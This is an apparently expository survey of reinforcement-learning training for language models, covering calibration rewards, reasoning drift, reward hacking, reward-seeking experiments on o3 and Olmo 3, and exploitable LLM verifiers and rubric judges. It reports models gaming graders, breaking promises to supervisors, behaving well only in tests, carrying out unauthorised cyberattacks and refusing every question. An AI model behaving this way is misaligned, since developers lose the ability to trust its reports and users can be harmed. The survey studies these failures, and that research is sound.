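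The rule worked fairly well. No run above the threshold stopped answering, and when the ratio was low enough, the model in every run ended up answering at most 20% of new problems. For a model with 70.1% accuracy, the threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 2.3. At a penalty of 3, an ideal model would still answer the many easy questions it was sure of, but a real one may stop answering those too, because an update on one question also changes how it responds to others.

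*KARL* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which scoring correct answers 1, "I don't know" 0 and wrong answers −1 led models to decline every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain wrong answers and an occasional "I don't know", but nothing correct. If seven answers earn −1 and one "I don't know" earns 0, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65. Once the model declines every time, all its scores are 0, and it stops learning because the scores no longer differ. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of stall mathematically and presents it as a caution against using penalties alone to fix guessing.

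### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but asks it to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

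If the model's real chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, but −0.63 if it states 90%. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Some penalties for bad forecasts lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0. The squared penalty never exceeds 1, which is enough to remove this incentive.

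Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and also tested it on six other question sets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model with 90% stated confidence and 60% accuracy has an error of 0.3.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
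|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, calibration improved on HotpotQA because the model was overconfident throughout and became right more often. On the other tests, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It roughly halved the error on the other tests, but the remaining error there, 0.21, is still large enough that a user who relied on the model's confidence figures would often be misled.

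Stated confidence and penalties for errors are closely related. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t, and scores accepted answers as 1 − t when right and −t when wrong. This is the earlier penalty scheme with threshold t, rescaled. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward. Training on RLCR is therefore like training for every penalty at once, and the user can choose the threshold afterwards.

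The method has been less reliable in newer tests. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a similar reward.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while its accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper acknowledges that the researchers had done little tuning, so the result shows only that good calibration doesn't come automatically.

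A likely obstacle is that models rarely vary the confidence they give. GRPO can't teach a model that 60% would have been better than 90% if every sampled answer gives 90%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found few distinct confidence values per question during ordinary training with calibration rewards. Calibration error fell, but the model got worse at giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Both can happen together because a model that gives 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, even though its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

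Supervised fine-tuning on confidence statements beforehand doubled the number of distinct values and improved both measures without hurting accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a similar warm-up on math. It gave the best calibration of any of their methods, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the fine-tuning caused forgetting.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

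When a model is trained on outcomes, its written reasoning has to lead to the right answer but doesn't have to be readable. R1-Zero mixed languages, and later models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which the phrase "Ear illusions" appears for no apparent reason. They also cite work by Jose, who found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. Such passages may therefore help the model even if people can't follow them, which matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

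Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between human language and the model's output:

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))].

Here P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x, and π is the model's distribution. The drift is large when the model assigns very low probability to things people would write. Nobody can calculate P, but the theorems only require that it exists.

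They prove three results:

1. Under a correctness reward, drift has no upper limit. The reward depends on the total probability of the right answer, added up over every possible piece of reasoning that leads to it. A model can move all of that probability to unreadable reasoning without losing any reward.
2. Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a limit. The model has to keep giving reasonable probability to the example texts, and those texts are a fixed distance from human language.
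3. Any cap on drift also caps the reward. Whatever the cap, a looser one allows a higher maximum reward.

The first result shows what training permits but does not establish what it causes. It applies to any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, including sequences that no real algorithm would produce, and it does not account for the KL penalty that many developers use.

Sullivan and Koller's proof of their third result is too weak to support their conclusion that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. Their measure of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning, so it rises when a model stops making mistakes that people sometimes make. If people would answer a question wrongly 1% of the time, the measured drift rises by about 0.07 each time training makes those wrong answers a thousand times rarer in the model's output. This rise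 has no limit, so a model that wrote perfectly clear English and was never wrong would have infinite drift.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning would usually be wrong on problems too hard for people. If a model kept writing such reasoning before correct answers, they argue, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. But a correct argument can be easy to read even if few people would have found it. DeepSeek's results are better evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance, because a reward for staying in one language slightly lowered R1's performance.

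### Why drift appeared on new tasks

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning for each. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

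| Model | Accuracy before, first answer / last answer | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The last column compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning over all the cut-off points. A negative number means that reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning, which was the case for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave nearly the same differences (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

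The two accuracy figures before training suggest a reason. After answering a problem, the base models went on to invent and answer further questions, and the checker marked only the last answer. The two figures count different problems, so adding them shows that Qwen was already getting about 61% right, either in its last answer or in an earlier one. About two thirds of its improvement could come from learning to stop after answering the problem. Llama and Gemma had totals of only 8% and 3%, so they had to find methods they had rarely used before.

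A model that can already solve a problem has learned readable solutions from text that people wrote, and training can reinforce them. *RL's Razor* suggests that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model, which for Qwen were ordinary worked answers. A model without such solutions has to change more, and the reward doesn't favour readable successes over unreadable ones as it searches. The direction of the change then depends partly on luck. When Sullivan and Koller had models from the other runs do the guessing, the Llama and Gemma runs were worse at following one another after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, while the Qwen runs were better.

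This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in its pre-training as well as its starting accuracy. The readability test also can't fully separate strange language from poor reasoning. In one example, the trained Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which would be hard to follow even in perfect English. Llama still got 77% of problems wrong, so its solutions must have contained a good deal of confused reasoning.

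*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used a similar test, in which another model predicts the answer from the reasoning, and also measured how much the reasoning affected the answer. On some tasks, both measures were low after training with outcome rewards, and models trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much. The reasoning on those tasks was of little use to a reader or to the model. Supervised training on a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures substantially, and they kept rising during reinforcement learning.

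## When a model learns to please the grader

A model can earn an outcome reward by doing the task or by passing the check another way, and training strengthens whichever it did. In several experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. During training, versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 became more responsive to what they had learned about their grader's preferences. Researchers looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

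### Doing the task and passing the check

In the earlier task of adding up the primes below n, a program could pass all three tests by storing 2, 10 and 17 and returning the right one for each test. Storing the answers is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found something similar on tasks where a model must work out a logical rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the submitted rule gave the right label for each example. After RLVR, the models stopped looking for a general rule and listed the labels one by one.

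Models can cheat even when they understand the task. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up of a task. METR found that these models knew users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked.

Reward hacking is something a model does, while reward-seeking is a possible reason for its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that repeats a shortcut because it worked before is hacking, without necessarily representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it expects the grader to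 reward it, and it then scores the same as a model that simply does what its developers want.

Reward-seeking could spread further than an ordinary skill. A method for finding primes helps on very few training problems, but working out what will pass the checker may help on nearly all of them, because every problem has a checker. If training strengthens this habit on coding problems, the habit may also raise scores on science or office tasks, and training will then strengthen it there too.

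Højmark and colleagues see several dangers in a reward-seeking model. When no grader is present, nothing keeps it acting as its developers intend. Safety tests become less informative, because the model may behave well only to pass them. Developers usually remedy a bad shortcut by adding training problems on which the shortcut fails, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on those problems too.

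### How far learned shortcuts spread

The open research group EleutherAI built a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of weakness in the checkers, plus one secure checker. A program that passes a weak checker and fails the secure one has probably exploited the weakness. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models became much better at exploiting weaknesses absent from the training examples, whether or not the prompts included a request to hack. Qwen 3 models were far less prone to extend the hacking to new weaknesses, so the same kind of training can teach one model a general habit and another only a few specific exploits.

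*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four artificial tasks with built-in loopholes that the models were not told to look for. The models learned to behave safely only in test-like situations, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score they had access to. Their ordinary task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only performance would have missed the problem.

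Some of these strategies carried over to other tasks, but in what the paper calls "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable model to others trained to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning. In several cases, the strategies were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning than when learned by imitation.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that appears in unrelated situations after training on something narrow. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also give harmful advice or deceive people. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked emergent misalignment to reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, because the models treated the grader's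 approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares training runs in which a model learned to hack with runs in which it did not. Misalignment rose clearly at about the time hacking began and did not rise in the runs without hacking. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore unlikely to have been the cause, though the runs with hacking may have differed in other ways.

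Inoculation prompting, a change to the training prompts, removed most of the effect. The developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting, so the model can hack to earn the reward without going against its instructions. Models trained this way had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. They still learned to hack, however, and Højmark and colleagues caution that the method can still generalise in undesirable ways.

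*Shallow Beliefs* also tested teaching the same idea in advance, through synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief more often, including under hostile prompts and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But the documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment. A model can evidently express a belief consistently without the belief much affecting how later training generalises.

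Smaller open models show the effect too, though not in every run. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was one of the most misaligned. The worst individual examples came from models steered with prompts, but some models trained on synthetic documents misbehaved more often, so a single rate doesn't show how serious the misbehaviour is.

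In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which describes Hacker-Opus, a model they had trained to hack its rewards. They report that Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, while the model they started from never did. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind real incidents in which Anthropic's models went beyond their authorised tasks. Comparing the model before and after training can't separate the effect of hacking from that of other changes in training, so the runs without hacking in *Shallow Beliefs* are a better control. But unauthorised attacks are much more serious than cheating on a coding test, and they suggest that the habit of hacking isn't always confined to exercises.

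Anthropic admits in its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up, which a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It is also repairing or removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve, as do Qi and colleagues.

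### Teaching a model what its grader likes

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is seeking reward, and asking it doesn't settle the matter either. When Højmark and colleagues put a conflict between a grader and a user into the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Other models reasoned that siding with users was what a grader would reward. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning and compared the resulting behaviour:

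1. They chose a harmless matter of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a list comprehension, which does the same thing in one line of Python.
2. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a made-up European Union law.
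3. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news stories and academic papers.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

Let R₁ be the share of answers with list comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other party prefers loops, and R₂ the share when the preferences are swapped. If R₁ − R₂ is positive, the model sides with the grader. For averages over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues used the gap in log-odds,

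Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)),

because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time can't become much more common in percentage points.

The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, because a model could have copied behaviour it read about. They also set two parties' preferences against each other. If the documents had covered only the grader, a model might have used more list comprehensions just because it had recently read a lot about them, as OpenAI's shorter account of the study points out. It might also have inferred that users want whatever the grader wants. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about the European law, concluded that the leadership must support it, and adopted the style the law required.

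To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had learned to please. A method that always picked the grader would have failed this check.

### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more

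The main experiment used versions of o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run trained only the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how a finished model would behave. Across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little. If training had made o3 more responsive to documents of any kind, those results should have changed more.

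Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. In one fictional world, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

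| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late version usually broke its promise when the leadership wanted honesty and kept it when the leadership wanted the task finished. It often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict.

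The late version of o3 already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table before it read any of the documents, so that figure doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. Documents that described a grader who valued honesty changed its behaviour more. The early version became more honest in both worlds, probably because all the documents often mentioned honesty and promises.

In a separate set of tests, the two versions of o3 discussed graders in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. These rates were almost the same for both versions, even though they responded so differently to the documents. Counting mentions of graders therefore seems to be a poor substitute for changing a model's beliefs and watching what it does.

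On the same measurement, training gpt-oss-120b to reward hack raised the average shift in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Practice at cheating therefore also made the model more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences on other tasks. This doesn't show the reverse, that reward-seeking models always end up hacking.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good model for checking the result because its developers published versions from before and after RLVR, whereas Højmark and colleagues could access the o3 versions only through their collaboration with OpenAI. During a training course in AI safety, vigji (2026) repeated the method in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect. The code, documents and results are public.

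The negative result shows that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but there are several possible reasons for the difference. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for reward-seeking to develop, or too few tasks on which thinking about the grader helped. It may also be less able to work out what a grader rewards. The two models were also trained differently before RLVR. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and either stage could affect what RLVR strengthens later.

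Olmo 3 does seem to learn something about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model mentioned that it was being evaluated on five safety benchmarks. Such remarks were rare in pre-training (about 1%), became much more common with supervised fine-tuning, almost disappeared with DPO and increased again with RLVR. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which had about three more weeks of RLVR than Olmo 3 32B Think but otherwise the same training data, made them about twice as often. If both results hold for the same versions, RLVR made Olmo more likely to remark on a test but not to side with the grader.

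The documents themselves could also explain a negative result. They have to change what a model does as well as what it can recall, and Højmark and colleagues found that their models recalled the new information only rarely in some coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* shows that documents can change a model's stated views without having the expected effect on its training. A negative result is therefore convincing only if the same documents change the behaviour of a version of Olmo 3 that is known to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues made the equivalent check with gpt-oss-120b.

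The two studies do not establish how common reward-seeking is. The o3 result comes from several versions of one model in one training run, and the Olmo 3 result comes from a different model with a different training history. An experiment that started from one model and varied only the amount or variety of reinforcement learning would give better evidence about the cause.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

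*Physics of RL*, a theoretical post, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training should produce reward-seeking. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. Let p be the share that do, a their success rate, and b the success rate of the rest. The average reward is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Training can raise this in two ways. It can make reasoning about the grader more common, which helps only if a is larger than b, or it can improve the ordinary skill b. When p and b each depend on one adjustable number through the sigmoid function, the two pushes are proportional to

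- p(1 − p)(a − b) for reasoning about the grader
- (1 − p)b(1 − b) for the ordinary skill.

As an illustration, if p = 1%, a = 80% and b = 50%, the push towards reasoning about the grader is about 0.003, and the push on the ordinary skill is about 0.25, 83 times as large. The ordinary skill soon reaches 80%, and reasoning about the grader then no longer has an advantage. On a single task, p has hardly changed by then.

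Now suppose there are many such tasks, each of which needs its own ordinary skill, while reasoning about the grader carries over fully from one task to the next. Every task then adds to the same habit. With 100 tasks the push on that habit is 100 times as large, about 0.3, but the push on each ordinary skill is still 0.25. Holding a at 80% and following the two quantities until the ordinary skills have caught up gives these results:

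| Number of tasks | Share of attempts that reason about the grader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% |
| 100 | 5.4% |
| 130 | 99% |

The change is abrupt because training reinforces a habit more strongly as it becomes more common. If the habit starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the switch comes at about 1,200 tasks instead of about 125. *Physics of RL* reports this sort of relationship, in which greater task variety can still make reward-seeking dominant when it starts out rarer. The effect persists under a fixed training budget because dividing the same amount of practice among more tasks slows the improvement of each ordinary skill, while the shared habit still benefits from all the practice.

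The result assumes that reasoning about the grader helps. If a is smaller than b, the push is negative, and training on more tasks makes the habit disappear faster. The result also assumes that the habit carries over between tasks better than ordinary skills do. If skills such as arithmetic carry over equally well, both pushes grow together and variety gives reward-seeking no advantage. In the GURU experiments, ordinary skills carried over well between some subjects and hardly at all between others.

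The post acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, real attempts don't divide neatly into those that involve the grader and those that don't, and ordinary skill may also make reward-seeking more effective. Simulations with less uniform tasks gave a similar pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as the ordinary skills.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of argument measurable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait, meaning any feature of a model's behaviour, more or less common. The researchers report that the framework held up in tests on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training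 favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

Developers add varied tasks to teach skills that carry over, but the same variety could strengthen a model's habit of looking for the grader's preferences. Better results on unfamiliar tests would not distinguish the two effects. The o3 results fit this account but don't test it, because the versions differed in the amount of training as well as its variety. A direct test would keep the total training fixed and change only the number of different tasks. It would count correct answers and also use conflicting beliefs to measure reward-seeking.

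### Does "reward-seeking" read too much into behaviour?

Turner argued in 2022, and Højmark and colleagues accept, that a model can reliably take actions that earn high rewards without representing reward at all. Training changes a model's parameters after each score, but a high score doesn't have to become the model's goal. On this view, a model that tampers with a test may have learned to get a coding task marked as finished by any available means. That habit might be confined to coding and have little to do with graders in general.

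The o3 experiment answers part of this objection. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain why the late version broke its promise 87% of the time in one fictional world and 9% in the other on the same task. Something about the grader's supposed preferences affected what it did. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by this sensitivity, and they apply the term only to the kinds of task they tested. Their definition doesn't require the model to value reward for its own sake, so it includes a model that pleases graders only to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue some other aim later.

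The experiments on programming style allow a milder interpretation. One of the synthetic documents presents list comprehensions as a sign of expertise and gives them a 96% pass rate on code quality checks. A model that reads this may treat the grader as an expert on good code and follow its advice for the user's benefit. This interpretation fits the honesty experiment less well, because breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor is hard to see as serving the user better. Even in that experiment, the results can't establish whether o3 was seeking the reward itself or had learned to trust whatever a grader approves.

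Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easily hacked tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping the model earn reward. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

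Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, makes a different criticism in *Fitness-Seekers*, that reward-seeking gets too much of the attention. It describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, because they all lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Redwood is far from certain that any of them will arise, particularly since inoculation prompting can let well-aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward. An experiment that changes only beliefs about the grader could miss a model with one of the other motivations. A low score on the test used for o3 and Olmo 3 would then rule out reward-seeking without showing that the model does what its developers intend.

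## Scoring more than the final answer

A final-answer check rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording, gives full credit to lucky guesses and ignores most of what makes a reply useful. Developers have therefore tried using language models to check answers, grading replies against lists of criteria and scoring the reasoning itself. Anthropic has also tested training material that teaches a model why some behaviour is better. These methods have improved results on the tasks they were built for, but there is much less evidence that the improvements extend to other subjects. Models can learn to exploit the new graders too.

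### Language models that check answers

Rule-based checkers work worst on free-form answers, because there are so many ways to write a correct one. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a physics problem about the work needed to push a box. The reference answer was 4.9 J, and the checker rejected the model's answer of 4.9 N·m, even though a joule is a newton metre.

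In a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, the checker accepted only 22.2%. Huang and colleagues found that the same software accepted 47% of correct answers to questions from the same collection. The rate evidently depends on the sample, but in both cases more than half of the correct answers would receive no reward.

Ma and colleagues trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to do the checking instead. Given the question, the reference answer and the short answer from the end of the response, it reasons in writing about whether the two answers are equivalent, then outputs true or false. They trained it on Gemini's verdicts because running Gemini itself on every training answer would have cost too much. On the same 50,000 answers, the small model agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often it accepts wrong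 answers, because Gemini had accepted every answer in the sample.

To compare the two checkers as sources of reward, Ma and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps under identical conditions.

| Test | Rule-based checker | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 37.9% | 39.4% |
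| Graduate-level questions in 285 fields (SuperGPQA) | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Math average | 50.0% | 50.4% |

The model trained with the language-model verifier scored slightly higher on every test. Its lead on GPQA was three questions out of 198. Over a short run, then, training with a checker that missed most correct answers lowered the model's scores by no more than about two points.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that rule-based rewards can make a model worse as the amount of free-form, multi-subject training data grows. In the paper's 2025 version, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rule-based rewards scored 26.2% on a multi-subject test after 20,000 examples and 16.9% after 100,000. When a language model of the same size checked the answers instead, the score rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The rules may have repeatedly rejected the same kinds of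 answer and pushed the model towards whatever form they accepted.

Su and colleagues also use soft scores. Their verifier outputs a single token, 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch, and the soft reward is the probability it assigns to 1. If the reference is "lower consumer demand" and the answer is "people bought less", a verifier that assigns a 70% probability to a match gives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. Soft scores raised multi-subject accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm but made almost no difference with another (29.0% against 29.1%). They also changed little in mathematics, probably because the verifier's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1 for most answers.

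A strong verifier can be very accurate. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about an answer such as a matrix or an interval. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. The researchers then used a strong verifier to train four models on problems with such answers. The models improved on these problems and also on numerical and multiple-choice tests, so the gains transferred to other answer formats. However, three of the four were base models, which often improve after almost any training on reasoning.

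A verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers can still accept deliberately wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on such answers, including gibberish and statements that the answer was correct. General-Reasoner's verifier had recognised 86% of the correct answers that rules had missed, the most of any verifier compared, but it accepted wrong answers with a misleading opening 22% of the time. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own small verifier, it became more accurate on ordinary answers, but the rate at which it accepted wrong answers with a misleading opening rose from 22% to 35%.

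Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing any reasoning were much harder to trick. The main types of trick almost never worked on a 3-billion-parameter verifier of this kind. When Huang and colleagues trained a math model with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o's separate grading. Written reasoning helps a verifier with difficult comparisons, but it also creates more chances for a misleading answer to influence the verdict.

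### Grading against a list of criteria

A verifier still needs a reference answer, which is of limited use for a summary or a medical question with many good replies. With a rubric, a judge can assess such replies one criterion at a time, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose an article reports that a council approved a $40 million budget. Summary A is "The council approved the budget." Summary B is "The council approved the $40 million budget, and the mayor resigned", but the mayor did not resign.

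| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the council's approval | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes the size of the budget | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no more than 20 words | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) writes the score as

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Summary A gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Summary B gets 1.0, in spite of the invented resignation.

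In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue that this kind of partial credit is a better training signal than a pass-or-fail result or one overall score. For example, if two replies would both fail a pass-or-fail check, a rubric can still give a higher score to one that meets two criteria than to one that meets none.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared rubrics with a language-model judge that gave each reply one overall rating. The best version of their rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so 7% would raise a score of 40% to 42.8%. Rubrics also helped smaller judges match the intended preferences more closely. The GPQA result is more relevant to transfer because GPQA is multiple choice, while HealthBench itself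 uses rubrics.

A model can exploit a rubric by getting the judge to credit criteria it hasn't met or by meeting the criteria with a bad reply. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the replies separately.

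At regular points in training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The weak judge's mistakes also affected results on HealthBench, an outside test. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

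Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric into the trained model's prompt, had it write replies, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the middle of training, close to when the panel's scores peaked, even though the training reward kept rising.

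Even with the strong judge, the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubrics. When it used them to compare medical replies from before and after training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

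The content of the rubrics suggests why. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with only 8.6% for criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Its replies became longer and contained more false claims. This is the mistake with Summary B on a larger scale. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link as a correlation because they didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights. Their judges were all language models, and they ran each training setup once.

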